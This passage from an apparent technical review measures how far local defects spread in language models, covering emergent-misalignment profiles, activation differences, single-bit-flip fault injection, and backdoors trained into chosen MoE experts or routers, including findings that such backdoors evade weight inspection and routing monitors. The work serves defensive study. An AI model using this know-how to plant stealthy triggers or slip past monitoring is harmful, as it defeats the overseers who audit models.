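A shift of 0 means no change, and 1 means that every scored answer shows the behaviour. The division makes behaviours with different starting rates easier to compare, but it can also give a smaller rise a larger shift. Gemma-4-31B started with deceptive answers 70.3% of the time, and an average rise of 12.3 points gives a shift of 0.425. Gemma-3-12B's hallucination rate started at 31.8% and rose by 14.0 points, but its shift is 0.200. The formula also handles decreases badly, since they can produce values far below −1. A fall from 70% to zero, for example, gives −2.33. Raw rates should therefore accompany the shifts, as they do in EMERGE.

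The researchers trained eight open models on each of 13 harmful datasets, for 104 fine-tuned models in total, and compared their EMERGE profiles with their harm rates on the eight standard questions. The harm rate was a good guide to the overall amount of change, with a rank correlation of 0.84 with the average shift. One pattern, in which all eight behaviours rise together, accounted for 77.5% of the variation between models trained on the same data.

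The harm rate was a poor guide to which behaviours had changed. Among 1,317 pairs of fine-tuned models with identical harm rates, the largest difference on any one behaviour was typically 0.28, compared with about 0.07 when the same model was measured twice on different samples of questions. In 68% of the pairs, at least one behaviour differed by more than 0.20, and deception was the most common source of these large differences. Training on insecure code and training on wrong mathematics both gave an average harm rate of 0.00, but the insecure code shifted discrimination by 0.18 and the wrong mathematics shifted deception by 0.31.

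The differences between profiles were largest at low and moderate harm rates. This matters because claims of containment normally rest on a low rate. The study trained each combination of model and dataset only once, so some of the differences may come from chance variation in training. It also did not confine its adapters to one part of the network, so its results are evidence about how to measure spread, not about how far a local defect spreads.

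Even eight scores cover only the behaviours someone thought to include. A defect that makes a model worse at remembering instructions, for example, could leave all eight unchanged.

### Differences in internal activations

The most specific measure compares the models' internal states. For layer ℓ and token position j, the difference is

δ(ℓ, j) = h_defective(ℓ, j) − h_reference(ℓ, j)

where h is the vector in the residual stream after that layer. Evaluators need some way to summarise these vectors over many tokens and texts, and the choice affects the result. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* averaged the vectors themselves over 10,000 texts, which keeps only what the differences have in common. If a defect moves activations by 3 units in one direction on half the texts and by 3 units in the opposite direction on the rest, the average vector is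 zero. The average length of the vectors is still 3. Another common summary is cosine distance, which is one minus the cosine of the angle between the two models' activations. It ignores changes in length, so doubling every number in a vector gives a distance of zero.

Activation differences can reveal changes that ordinary questioning misses. In the same study, an AI agent tried to work out what each fine-tuned model had learned. It identified the general subject for 91% of the models when it had the activation differences and five questions per model, but for only 39% when it had 50 questions per model and no activation differences.

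A difference in activations may have no effect on the output, however. To test for one, the experimenters reset the activations along the average shift to their reference values. With u as a vector of length one in the direction of the shift, each activation h in the fine-tuned model became

h − ((h − h_reference)·u) u

This made all three models worse at predicting their fine-tuning data, so the shift did affect their output on that data. On unrelated text, predictions improved in two of the models. In the third, Gemma 3 1B, the effect was no larger than from resetting arbitrary directions, so the test gave no clear evidence that the shift affected its predictions on that text.

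Finding no readable shift is not evidence that a change was contained, either. Ordinary chat tuning changes a model's behaviour a great deal, turning a text predictor into an assistant, but it left little or no trace that the method could detect.

#### Internal shifts without visible behaviour

An exploratory experiment on two small Llama models suggests that activations can change with much less harmful training data than it takes to change judged behaviour. The experimenter trained adapters on medical advice in which 5%, 10%, 25%, 50% or 100% of the examples were harmful, and compared each model's activations at layer 12 with those of a model trained only on good advice. With 5% harmful examples, the cosine distance was 28% of its value when all the examples were harmful, and with 10% it was 45%. On a set of open-ended questions, judges flagged a meaningful share of answers only when all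 the training examples were harmful. On questions chosen to bring out misalignment, for instance by raising the stakes or offering a fixed choice of options, they also did so at 50%.

The gap probably overstates how much misalignment the judges missed. A distance is never negative, and two models trained on good advice with different random seeds would also be some distance apart, so the 28% is meaningful only relative to that baseline. A judge's cut-off, by contrast, turns small changes into zeros. The experiment also used one kind of harmful data and very little computing power.

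A blast radius is a change in behaviour, so an internal shift like this one does not enlarge it by itself. But a test that finds no change in behaviour covers only the inputs it used, and in this experiment better questions exposed changes that the first set had missed. An evaluator who finds an internal shift should report it separately, look for inputs on which it might affect the output, and undo the shift to see whether behaviour changes. If neither test finds an effect, the defect is plausibly contained for the behaviours and inputs tested.

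### What to report

No single number can describe both the range and the size of off-target change. A useful report would give a profile by distance from the target, the worst category as well as the mean, and the ratio of off-target to on-target change. Suppose an adapter trained to give bad medical advice produces these harm rates:

| Subject of the questions | Reference model | Defective model | Change (points) |
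|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine (on-target) | 1% | 61% | +60 |
| Nutrition and fitness | 1% | 19% | +18 |
| Personal finance | 1% | 7% | +6 |
| Car repair | 1% | 4% | +3 |
| Programming | 1% | 2% | +1 |

The mean off-target change is 7 points, and the worst is 18. Dividing by the on-target change of 60 gives ratios of 0.12 and 0.30. The rows also show that the effect shrinks with distance from medicine, which the mean alone does not show.

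#### A profile by distance

Rinberg, Shilov and colleagues (2025), in *RippleBench*, give a general formula for such a profile:

profile(x) = average of [score(reference, c) − score(defective, c)] over all concepts c at distance x from the target

One study measured how the effects of unlearning, which is training meant to remove particular knowledge from a model, vary with distance from the target. Starting from 584 topics in a test of hazardous biology, the researchers found related Wikipedia articles and generated 352,961 multiple-choice questions from them. They measured distance by the similarity of the articles' numerical representations. They tested eight unlearning methods on Llama3-8B-Instruct. Accuracy fell most near the target for all eight, and with most of them it recovered further away. The recovery was smooth with a method called ELM, but with two others, TAR and GradDiff,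 large losses persisted at every distance. Earlier evaluations of these methods with MMLU had reported only minimal losses.

The profile depends on the definition of distance. When Rinberg and colleagues ranked articles by their similarity to the one on Agent Orange, a herbicide used in war, the nearest seven included an album of the same name, a food dye and the colour orange. Similarity of subject may also be the wrong measure for some defects. In emergent misalignment, training on bad medical advice can affect answers about politics, which are far from medicine in subject but perhaps close in the kind of character they express. A report should therefore use at least two measures of distance, such as similarity of subject and similarity of wording, and choose them before looking at the results.

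#### The worst category

The mean can hide a large change in one category. In EMERGE, Gemma-4-31B's mean shift across eight behaviours and 13 datasets was 0.079, the second lowest of the eight models. Its shift in deception was 0.425, while its shift in each of the other seven behaviours was below 0.07.

The highest of many noisy estimates tends to be too high, because the category that ranks worst is likely to be one whose rate was raised by chance. Measuring that category again on new questions corrects this bias. Each rate also needs a confidence limit, since a category with few questions can show no harmful answers by chance.

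#### Off-target change divided by on-target change

A weak defect will usually cause little off-target change, whether or not anything contains it. Dividing by the on-target change makes defects of different strengths easier to compare:

ratio = average size of off-target change / size of on-target change

Both quantities in the ratio must be in the same units. For a rough sense of scale, *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution* (Hunter, Terry et al., 2026) found a median ratio of 0.27 across 24 traits, pooling changes made by prompting and by training.

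The ratio is meaningless when the on-target change is close to zero. In EMERGE, training Qwen3.8-27B to hallucinate changed its hallucination rate by 0.000, and training it to be sycophantic changed its sycophancy by −0.001, on small sets of questions about subjects absent from the training data. The training may have had little effect on this model, in which case its mean shift of 0.001, which looked like almost perfect resistance to spread, is not evidence of containment. Hunter and colleagues avoided this problem by excluding cases in which the targeted trait had barely changed.

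The choice of on-target test can distort the ratio in either direction. The unlearning methods reduced accuracy much more on the original hazardous questions than on new questions about the same topics, so using only the original questions would overstate the on-target change and make the ratio too small. Testing for one exact output can understate the on-target change. After an attempt to remove a backdoor from Llama-2-7B-Chat, about 65% of answers to triggered prompts contained the implanted refusal word for word, but about 99% were refusals in some wording. Counting only exact matches would make the ratio about one and a half times too large.

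## Experiments that corrupt single weights or bits

The most direct way to measure a blast radius is to damage one stored value in a model, run it, and compare the results with those of an undamaged copy. Engineers call this fault injection, and they used it on chips and conventional software long before language models existed. The experimenter chooses exactly which value changes and by how much, which isn't possible with training because the changes it makes to the weights depend on the data and the random seed. Fault injection needs no training data, so quirks in the data can't explain the result. The experimenter can also restore the original value and damage another, repeating the test thousands of times.

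Restoring the original value is a useful control. In *BitFlipScope*, Karamat, Saif and Chamon (2025) flipped one bit in an 8-bit version of Llama 3.2 3B, and the model's accuracy on MMLU fell from 61% to 3.2%. Copying the correct values back into the damaged matrix restored the full 61%, so the fault alone had caused the loss. They also switched off the whole layer that contained the fault, which brought accuracy back to 51%. This removes the fault too, so the remaining 10-point loss must come from losing the layer's normal computation.

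### What a flipped bit does to a weight

Computers store each weight as a row of bits, and a fault typically flips one or more of them from 0 to 1 or from 1 to 0. *SBFA* (Guo, Chakrabarti and Fan, 2025) gives the example of a weight of 0.5 in float16, a common 16-bit format. Flipping its last bit gives 0.500488, and flipping its sign bit gives −0.5. Flipping the top bit of the exponent, the part that sets the number's scale, gives 32,768. In models compressed to 8-bit integers, a flip can't change a weight as drastically, because it moves the weight by at most 128 of the 256 steps in its range.

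### Random faults in three models

Huang, Di and Li (2026), in *Not All Errors Are Equal*, tested single bit flips in three open models, Phi-3.5-mini, DeepSeek 7B and Gemma 7B. They used seven reasoning benchmarks, two multilingual, two mathematics and two programming. For each test question they ran ten trials, each with one flip at a random place in a random layer. Some flips hit stored weights, creating local defects that last for the rest of the answer. Others hit activations and directly corrupt only one step of the computation.

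They also varied when the fault struck: while the model was reading the prompt, while it was producing the first token of its answer, or at a later token. For weight flips, the average accuracies of the three models on four of the benchmarks were:

| Benchmark | No fault | Flip while reading | Flip at first token | Flip at a later token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC (science questions) | 76.31 | 74.93 | 75.82 | 76.31 |
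| BoolQ (yes/no questions) | 83.71 | 82.05 | 83.12 | 83.71 |
| GSM8K (school maths) | 61.22 | 59.29 | 59.02 | 60.23 |
| HumanEval (programming) | 42.43 | 38.23 | 37.43 | 41.85 |

On ARC and BoolQ the first token is the answer, so a later fault can't change it. Activation flips at that first token did more harm than weight flips, lowering BoolQ accuracy to 79.47%. In longer answers, a few tokens mattered much more than the rest. Huang and colleagues took one GSM8K problem and injected 100 faults at every fourth token. At most positions the model still got the answer right almost every time, but at two positions accuracy fell by up to 10 points. They suggest that the reasoning depends on such tokens, as it does on a number used in a calculation.

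Faults in the last few layers did slightly more damage than faults in earlier ones. With activation flips at the first token, Phi's accuracy on ARC was between 81.3% and 82.2% for each of the first 29 layers and between 80.2% and 80.4% for the last three. Later layers can dampen an error, and a fault near the end has few layers after it. Within the last layer, the most sensitive part was the matrix that projects the feed-forward block's wide inner vector back to the width of the residual stream. Flips there lowered the three models' accuracy on BoolQ by 7 to 10 points.

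The position of the bit mattered most. When activation flips occurred during reading, Phi's BoolQ accuracy was 62.8% for flips in the top exponent bit and between 80.5% and 92.9% for flips in the other 15 positions. Phi scores 84.0% without a fault, so the figures above that are probably noise, but the 21-point loss from the top exponent bit is much larger. Averaged over all 16 positions, that loss alone comes to 1.3 points, which matches the entire average loss that Huang and colleagues measured for random flips of this kind, so hardly any single fault causes a loss close to the average.

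### Tracing a collapse to one flip

*Rotated Robustness* (Liu and Chen, 2026) examined the rare cases where random bit flips severely damage a model. In each of 500 trials, every bit in the main weight matrices of OPT-125M, a small language model with 8-bit weights, had a 0.03% chance of flipping. Perplexity stayed close to its normal value of about 25 in most trials, but it rose above 100 in 26 of them (5.2%) and reached 6,442 in the worst.

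Each trial involved many flips, so a collapse could have come from their combined effect. To find out, Liu and Chen took the flips from some of the collapsed trials, narrowed down the set, and replayed the remaining flips one at a time on a clean copy. In these cases they found individual flips that could cause a collapse alone, which they call single points of failure. They verified one in each of three models:

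| Model | Perplexity before | Perplexity after one flip |
|---|---|---|
| OPT-125M | 25.17 | 2,480 |
| Llama-2-7B | 5.18 | 21,800 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 6.13 | 428,000 |

All three weights are in the first few layers, whereas Huang and colleagues found the greatest average harm in the last few. The two studies damaged different things, and three cases is a small sample, but the worst faults may not be in the layers where faults do the most harm on average.

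Single points of failure appear to be extremely rare. In 1,000 further trials on each of four models, between 0.1% and 3.4% ended with a perplexity above 100. The highest rate was for Qwen2.5-7B, where each trial flipped about 15.7 million of roughly 52 billion bits. If a single critical bit caused each of these failures, a rate of 3.4% would imply about 115 such bits in the model. Finding one by flipping one random bit per trial would then take around 450 million trials on average. A random flip is much more likely to ruin a model stored in a floating-point format, because a flipped exponent bit can multiply a weight by tens of thousands.

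A mean over random faults is a misleading summary. Suppose a type of fault has no effect in 999 trials out of 1,000 and lowers accuracy by 60 points in the other. The mean loss is 0.06 points, and a study with 100 trials has a 90% chance of including no failures. A useful report would also give the worst trial, the number of trials and the share in which the loss exceeded a stated threshold.

#### Why a few flips matter so much

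Part of the explanation is simple arithmetic. If a fault changes a weight by ΔW, and the weight multiplies an incoming activation x, the output of that matrix changes by

x × ΔW

Language models have a few activation channels with unusually large values. In OPT-125M, the weight that caused the collapse multiplied a channel that reached about 6, while neighbouring channels mostly stayed between −0.2 and 0.2. The same error in a neighbouring weight would have had at most about a thirtieth of the immediate effect. In the two larger models, the weight that ruined the model multiplied the channel with the highest peak among its matrix's inputs.

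Liu and Chen tested this explanation by mixing the channels before each matrix, so that no single weight was multiplied by the full value of a large channel, and adjusting the weights to compensate. With this change, none of the 1,000 random trials on each of the four models ended in collapse, and the highest perplexity was 15.52. They also compared two ways of allocating the same amount of mixing. After 100 flips chosen to do damage, Llama-2-7B had a perplexity of 5.31 when the largest channels got the most mixing, and 181,000 when the mixing was allocated at random. This is good evidence that large channels amplify faults, at least in 8-bit models.

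### Flips chosen to do damage

Deliberately chosen bit flips show how much damage a single flip can do in the worst case. Guo and colleagues tested seven models with 1.7 to 14 billion weights in a 16-bit format. In each model, one flip reduced accuracy to zero on both MMLU, where guessing scores 25%, and SST-2, a test of whether a film review is positive, where guessing scores 50%. Scores this far below chance suggest that the models had stopped giving valid answers. The damaged weights stayed within the normal range for their layer.

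Between 8 and 53 different bits per model could each push MMLU accuracy below chance. These counts come from the best of three runs and only 100 test questions, so they show that such bits exist but don't estimate how common they are. Flips chosen for their effect on MMLU also reduced the scores of Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B to zero on SST-2 and GSM8K. On ARC-Easy, the two models fell from 79% to 32% and from 83% to 41%, respectively, which is still above chance. As with OLMo-7B, a multiple-choice test may have understated the damage.

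#### The same flip in models built on the damaged one

Developers often build a vision-language model, which takes images as well as text, by attaching an image encoder to an existing language model and training the combination further. Wang, Larson and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing Single-Bit Flips on LLMs and Their Backbone-Matched VLMs*, asked whether a damaging flip in the original would also damage its descendants. They used three language models and three vision-language models built on each. For every language model they tested five sets of 64 bits, each set selected by a different method as likely to be harmful, and flipped one bit at a time. The fall in MMLU accuracy, relative to the undamaged model, was:

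| Language model | Fall under 10% | 10% to 50% | 50% or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 235 flips | 83 | 2 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 315 flips | 2 | 3 |
| Mistral-7B | 197 flips | 3 | 120 |

Even among bits selected as likely to be harmful, 78% had little effect when corrupted. Gemma-2 was almost unaffected. Wang, Larson and colleagues hypothesize that this is because its activations have fewer extreme channels.

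The flips were at least as damaging in the vision-language models. In each of the three built on Llama-2-7B, 79 of the 320 flips cut accuracy on questions about images by half or more, compared with two in Llama-2-7B itself on MMLU. This difference does not show that the vision-language models are more fragile, because accuracy can fall further on the image questions. Undamaged Llama-2-7B scores 47.1% on this MMLU test, so dropping to guessing is a relative fall of only 47%. The image questions are open-ended, and a collapsed model scores close to zero on them. The results suggest that a fault at one position can matter in several products, even after further training has changed the weights around it.

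### Faults in experts

Routing gives an MoE model some protection against random faults. Huang and colleagues compared Phi-3.5-mini with a larger MoE model from the same series. A weight flip during reading lowered the ordinary model's scores by 1.4 points on ARC and 2.3 on BoolQ, and the MoE model's by 0.7 and 1.5. They attribute the difference to many flips landing in experts that did not run, since only 20% to 30% of the experts were active on these tests. The MoE model also has about 11 times as many weights, which could account for some of the difference. Faults in the router were more serious, but the router holds less than 0.1% of the weights.

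This protection can fail completely when the faults are not random. In *Maximal Brain Damage Without Data or Optimization*, Galil, Kimhi and El-Yaniv (2026) reversed the signs of two weights in Qwen3-30B-A3B, one in each of two experts in different layers. Accuracy on 50 competition maths problems fell from 78% to zero. Accuracy was still 70% with 27 random sign flips in the model's first five layers.

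Another of their tests shows how a damaged expert can affect tokens that the router did not send to it. After a single exponent bit flip in one expert, the model produced gibberish from the first token of its answer, although the first several tokens did not pass through that expert. The expert had run while the model was processing the prompt, so the damage probably reached the answer through the stored attention state, although this is a single example.

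### Corruption in working hardware

Hardware also corrupts calculations by accident. In silent data corruption, a defective chip produces wrong results without reporting an error. Meta (2025) puts the rate at about one fault per thousand devices, compared with one per million for the bit flips that engineers used to worry about. *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training* (Ma, Pei and colleagues, 2025) cites six interruptions that Meta attributed to silent corruption during 54 days of training Llama 3, and Google's estimate of one event every week or two while training Gemini. Both figures cover only the events the companies noticed. *Silent data corruption*, a set of online notes, points out that Google does not say how it detected them or whether it would have caught small errors.

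The most detailed field evidence comes from 15 defective machines that a cloud provider had kept out of service. Ma and colleagues paired each with a healthy machine and ran identical training on both. Healthy machines produced identical results, so any difference within a pair came from the defect. In any one training step, the error in the gradient (the direction in which training moves the weights) was at most 5.1% of the gradient's size. When they trained models from scratch, the weights on the defective machines gradually drifted from those on the healthy machines, but the training loss was almost identical.

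They then fine-tuned Mistral-7B on several sets of questions. On CosmosQA, a reading test, the model from the healthy machine scored 90.8%, and most of those from defective machines scored about the same. Their answers differed from the healthy model's no more than if the training examples had been reordered. One defective machine produced a model that scored zero, after its loss jumped suddenly near the end of training. Two other models had similar jumps earlier in training but recovered. The machine that produced the zero-scoring model also trained normal models on two other sets of questions.

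These results show the same pattern as fault injection, with little effect in most cases and total failure in a few. Meta is more pessimistic, saying that training cannot absorb silent errors in most realistic situations and that corrupted gradients can spread to every machine in a cluster and go unnoticed for weeks or months. The two accounts are compatible, because Meta gives no rates for these outcomes and Ma and colleagues used single machines and fairly short runs. In both, the fault is in a chip and the resulting errors can change weights throughout the model, so the evidence helps show how often corruption is serious but not how far a local defect spreads.

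Single-flip experiments may understate the harm from real hardware faults, which can change several bits at once. *The Anatomy of Silent Data Corruption* (2026) simulated a data-centre chip down to its logic gates and describes multi-bit errors that cluster together. Huang and colleagues found that Phi's average accuracy across the 13 benchmarks was 63.97% after one flip and 61.92% after two flips in the same weight. *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training* (2026) injected recurring faults during training and found that their effect depended on the bit, the operation and the stage of the computation.

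### Lost competence and harmful behaviour

Fault injection has so far revealed much more about lost competence than about harmful behaviour. Researchers usually measure accuracy and perplexity, and a badly damaged model typically fails in an obvious way. After four sign flips, for instance, Qwen3-30B-A3B answered maths problems by repeating "I am a student". Most of these experiments would count a flip as harmless if it left accuracy unchanged but made the model's advice more dangerous.

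Some flips change a model's behaviour while barely reducing its accuracy. In one set of 64 bits in Llama-2-7B, Wang, Larson and colleagues found at least 14 that, when flipped, lowered MMLU accuracy by less than 10% but made the model give the same answer, most often "A", to more than half of the questions. Many other flips seem harmless, but measuring how often the model's responses are judged harmful, or scoring separate traits, would show whether any of them have more worrying effects.

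Random flips are unlikely to produce organised harmful behaviour because, unlike training, they do not adjust many weights together towards a particular result. The fact that most random flips are harmless is therefore weak evidence that a harmful adapter in the same place would be contained. However, Liu and Chen cite an attack in which one deliberately chosen bit flip was enough to plant a stealthy backdoor.

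## Experiments that place a backdoor in chosen experts or adapters

Random bit flips rarely produce organised behaviour, but an experimenter can train such behaviour into a chosen part of the network. A backdoor is convenient for measuring how well the behaviour stays confined to that part, because the experimenter can run the same prompt with and without the trigger.

### Two altered experts in one layer

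The most detailed measurements on MoE models come from BadMoE, an attack that Wang and colleagues tested on Mixtral, OLMoE and DeepSeek-MoE. Mixtral has 8 experts in each layer, and OLMoE and DeepSeek-MoE have 64. DeepSeek-MoE also has two shared experts, which the attack does not modify. In each model, they chose two experts in one layer, attached adapters to them and fine-tuned the model on data in which 1% of the examples contained a two-token trigger. Depending on the task, the implanted output was a fixed label, an insult at the start of the answer, or a refusal. The router and all other experts stayed frozen.

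Each backdoor run had a control run, called matched clean training, with the same trainable parts, budget, settings, random seed and data subset, but without the triggered examples. Each pair was repeated with three seeds.

On two sets of film reviews and one of news articles, the attack success rate was at least 98.3% in all three models. In 11 of the 12 combinations of model and classification task, average clean accuracy was within 0.8 points of that of a matched control trained on clean data. The exception was OLMoE on one of the film-review sets, where the backdoored model scored 97.4% and the control scored 89.5%. The control's scores had a standard deviation of 9.5 points across the three seeds, so the gap probably reflects at least one bad clean run rather than an improvement from the backdoor. With a single seed, such a run could have hidden real damage from the backdoor.

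The backdoor was weaker on a fourth task, labelling the emotion in tweets. Its average success rate was 61.6% on Mixtral and 76.3% on OLMoE, with large differences between seeds. Normal accuracy on clean inputs is weaker evidence of containment on this task, because a weak defect has less effect that could spread.

The altered experts' weights did not look unusual either. On Mixtral, Wang and colleagues compared the size of the weight changes in six backdoored runs with those in matched clean runs. The median ratio was 1.001, and the backdoored run had the larger change in three of the six pairs. Someone with a trusted copy of the model could identify the two altered experts but could not tell from the size of the changes whether they were malicious.

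They also adapted an older method, BadEdit, which edits every routed expert in one layer directly instead of training two of them. On the news articles, where guessing among the four topics scores about 25%, the results were:

| Model | Clean accuracy, matched clean training | Two experts trained: clean accuracy / attack success | Every expert in the layer edited: clean accuracy / attack success |
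|---|---|---|---|
| Mixtral | 91.7% | 92.5% / 99.6% | 31.8% / 92.4% |
| OLMoE | 92.6% | 92.8% / 100.0% | 25.0% / 95.2% |
| DeepSeek-MoE | 92.3% | 92.9% / 99.2% | 90.2% / 41.1% |

The table does not establish that altering fewer experts keeps the damage smaller, because the two methods also change the weights in different ways. In a fairer comparison, either all the experts or only the two selected ones were trained with the same trigger. Attack success rates on the insult task were similar, at 96.3% and 97.8% on Mixtral, but these rates do not measure off-target change.

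### Tests of necessity and sufficiency

Wang and colleagues ran two kinds of test on 200 inputs per model to find out whether the altered experts cause the implanted output, since a high attack success rate does not show that they do.

A necessity test takes away the suspected part and checks whether the behaviour disappears. They did this both by giving the two altered experts their clean weights back and by silencing them, which means setting their outputs to zero. They then did the same to two other experts as a placebo location. The number of triggered inputs, out of 200, that still produced the implanted output was:

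| Intervention | Mixtral | OLMoE | DeepSeek-MoE |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 196 | 198 | 199 |
| Clean weights in the altered experts | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Altered experts silenced | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Clean weights in two other experts | 196 | 198 | 199 |
| Two other experts silenced | 197 | 198 | 199 |

Silencing an expert also removes its normal contribution, which alone might have disrupted the answer. The last row makes this unlikely, because silencing two other experts had almost no effect. The row above it is a weaker control than it appears. Training had never changed those experts, so their clean weights were identical to the ones they replaced.

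A sufficiency test activates the suspected part where it would not normally act. One such test used 200 inputs without the trigger and forced the router to select the altered experts at the positions where the trigger would have been, keeping the number of selected experts and their total routing weight the same. None of the three models produced the implanted output. Selecting the altered experts therefore does not set off the backdoor unless the vector that enters them also carries some sign of the trigger.

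Measurements of the experts' outputs fit this explanation. When the trigger was present, the typical size of one altered expert's output rose from 0.295 to 4.566 in DeepSeek-MoE, from 0.122 to 0.599 in OLMoE and from 0.660 to 1.312 in Mixtral. The output of the other altered expert in each pair changed much less. An adapter can add more when the trigger is present because the amount it adds depends on the incoming vector.

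In the same measurements, the trigger raised the altered experts' routing mass over all the tokens in a prompt by only 0.29 to 0.51 percentage points. In Mixtral, it rose from 24.27% to 24.77%. A monitor that tracked average routing would register almost no change, even though the model's answer changed completely.

### Implanted outputs without the trigger

These tests explain the on-target behaviour, but the blast radius depends on what the models do without the trigger. Wang and colleagues tested the models with the implanted insult on 2,464 inputs that lacked the trigger: 300 multilingual examples, 164 programming problems, 500 chat prompts, 100 long documents and 200 items from each of seven other datasets. Mixtral and OLMoE never produced the insult, which is compatible with a true rate of up to about 0.16% on similar inputs. DeepSeek-MoE produced it once, on a news article.

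The criterion for false activations was stricter than the one for successes on triggered inputs. A triggered answer counted as a success if it contained the word "stupid" anywhere, but a trigger-free answer counted as a false activation only if it began with the full implanted sentence. A ruder tone, or the same insult later in the answer, would not have counted. The trigger-free inputs were also ordinary benchmark items, not altered versions of the trigger, so the result provides little evidence about inputs that nearly match the trigger.

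Scores on other tasks differed only slightly from those after matched clean training. Accuracy at classifying Amazon products was 2.5 points higher on Mixtral and 2.8 points lower on OLMoE. OLMoE's scores in four groups of MMLU subjects were between 0.3 and 0.9 points lower, and it solved 22 of 164 programming problems, compared with 24 after clean training. These differences are small enough to be chance, but OLMoE's MMLU and programming scores were all lower, so there may be a small real loss.

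### Frequent use of the altered experts

Wang and colleagues normally chose experts that the model seldom used on the attacker's task, so the off-target change may have been low simply because ordinary inputs rarely reached the damage. They tested this with a second backdoor in OLMoE, placed in two experts that were little used on general instructions but were the two most used in their layer when the model summarised chat conversations. One, the expert described earlier, handled 72% of the tokens in those conversations, and the other handled 55%.

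The backdoored model's summaries scored 35.07 on word overlap with reference summaries, compared with 34.89 for the model from matched clean training. The backdoor still worked on 499 of 500 triggered instructions. The summaries should have got worse if rare use had contained the defect, so the trigger condition contained it rather than rare use. The evidence comes from one model and one kind of task, and a word-overlap score would miss many changes in content or tone.

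Other results from the same work support the same conclusion. On Mixtral, accuracy on clean news articles was 92.5% whether the altered experts were frequently or rarely used. On OLMoE, it was 92.0% with frequently used experts and 92.8% with rarely used ones. The Mixtral experts chosen as rarely used still handled about 20% and 22% of the tokens in ordinary prompts, not far below the 25% that each would get if all eight were used equally, yet the model had no false activations.

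Even rarely used experts matter to a model's performance. As a defence, Wang and colleagues removed the experts in every MoE layer whose usage fell below a threshold. This eliminated the backdoor from OLMoE but did far more off-target damage than the backdoor had. The model's summarisation score fell from 31.56 to 5.90, and its accuracy on Amazon products fell from 52% to 24%.

#### Learning when not to act

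Changing only one part of a network does not guarantee that a backdoor will respond only to its trigger. The model has to learn that condition in training. In BadMoE, 99% of the training examples had no trigger and taught the model to answer normally. *Trigger the Straggler* (2026) shows that without such examples, a backdoor can affect ordinary inputs too. This attack changes only the router, with the aim of sending triggered inputs to a chosen group of experts and overloading the hardware that runs them. When training rewarded only the routing of triggered inputs, the router sent every token of those inputs to the chosen experts, but it did the same with ordinary inputs.

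Ordinary examples do not guarantee success either. Wang and colleagues also tried older kinds of trigger, training the same two experts with the same settings and the same share of triggered examples. In one version, each triggered example contained one of three phrases, chosen at random. On one set of film reviews, this version had attack success rates of 96% in Mixtral and 100% in OLMoE, but clean accuracy was close to chance, at 52.8% and 50.1%. The target label was "positive", so these scores are consistent with the models calling nearly every review positive, with or without a trigger. On the other set of film reviews, clean accuracy stayed at about 96% in both models, but the attack worked less than 10% of the time.

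All these runs altered the same number of experts in the same locations. The off-target effects ranged from no detectable change to loss of the whole task, so location alone does not determine the blast radius.

### Attention adapters in BadMoE

BadMoE's training adjusted the attention adapters mentioned earlier as well as the two experts, so the experiment does not quite test a local defect. The low off-target change applies to the experts and adapters together.

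In the necessity test, the two experts had their clean weights back but the attention adapters stayed in place, and the implanted output never appeared. The attention adapters therefore cannot produce it without the altered experts. But the altered experts may also depend on the attention adapters, for example to carry information about the trigger from one token to another. Testing this would require removing the attention adapters, keeping the altered experts and counting the implanted outputs again.

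The off-target results have the same weakness. The backdoored model's attention adapters trained alongside the altered experts, on data that mostly rewarded normal answers, so they could have learned to compensate for the experts' side effects. Matched clean training also adjusted the attention adapters, but that controls only for the general effects of training them. Training the same two experts with attention frozen would show whether the off-target change stays as small when the defect is confined to those experts.

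### An altered router and unaltered experts

*Routing-Mediated Structural Pseudo-Alignment in Sparse Mixture-of-Experts* (ICML 2026) trained only OLMoE's router and kept all the experts frozen. The resulting model gave the target output on about 99.8% of triggered inputs, and its accuracy on clean inputs did not drop.

The experimenters then looked for the experts responsible for the effect. In every MoE layer, they masked the expert that the trigger had made more active, so the router could not use it. Across eight seeds, the rate of target outputs fell from about 0.998 to about 0.23, while masking comparable experts had little effect. Most of the drop came from masking a single expert in layer 2. How much of the remaining 0.23 is due to the backdoor depends on how often an uncontaminated model would give the target output on the same inputs.

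None of the masked experts had been altered. The change was in the router, but it affected the output mainly through a normal expert in layer 2. A defect in one component can therefore act through another, and an auditor who found the layer-2 expert by masking would be wrong to call it faulty.

Silencing an expert shows whether the backdoor behaviour passes through it, while restoring its clean weights shows whether the behaviour depends on the changes to those weights. In BadMoE, both tests removed the backdoor, so the behaviour passed through the two altered experts and depended on their altered weights. In the router-only model, silencing the layer-2 expert removes most of the effect, but restoring its weights would do nothing because they are already clean.

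Examining the routing before the attack would not have revealed the problem either. The trigger already activated the same expert before any harmful training, but this route produced the target output only after the router had been trained.

#### A routing rule outside the weights

Some attacks rely partly on a mechanism outside the model's weights. *Who Speaks for the Trigger?* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes BadSwitch, which identifies a group of sensitive experts in each layer and restricts triggered inputs to them, while other inputs can use any expert. Something therefore has to recognise the trigger and impose the restriction while the model runs.

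This rule appears to account for much of the attack's success. Zhao and colleagues report an attack success rate of 100% for DeepSeek-MoE on both film reviews and news articles. When Wang and colleagues adapted the attack so that the model used its ordinary router, the rates were 9.3% and 1.1%. Across all their models and tasks, the adapted version never averaged more than 16%. Differences between the two implementations may explain some of the gap, but the original figures clearly cannot be attributed to altered weights alone.

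The clean scores for BadSwitch are also hard to interpret. On film reviews, DeepSeek-MoE's accuracy was 71.72% in the baseline and 94.55% with the backdoor. On news articles, its accuracy fell from 63.64% to 54.17%, and Qwen1.5-MoE's fell from 88.89% to 75.00%. A backdoor is unlikely to make a model 23 points better at judging reviews, so the baseline probably differs from the attacked model in other ways, such as the amount of useful training. Without a clean model given matching training, one cannot tell how much of each drop the backdoor caused.

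Zhao and colleagues also varied how many experts the triggered inputs could use in Switch Transformer, which has eight in each MoE block. If fewer experts meant better containment, clean accuracy should be highest with the smallest groups:

| Experts available to triggered inputs | Clean accuracy | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55.90% | 72.73% |
| 2 | 50.12% | 100.00% |
| 3 | 86.75% | 90.39% |
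| 5 | 53.49% | 70.12% |
| 8 (no restriction) | 88.92% | 87.01% |

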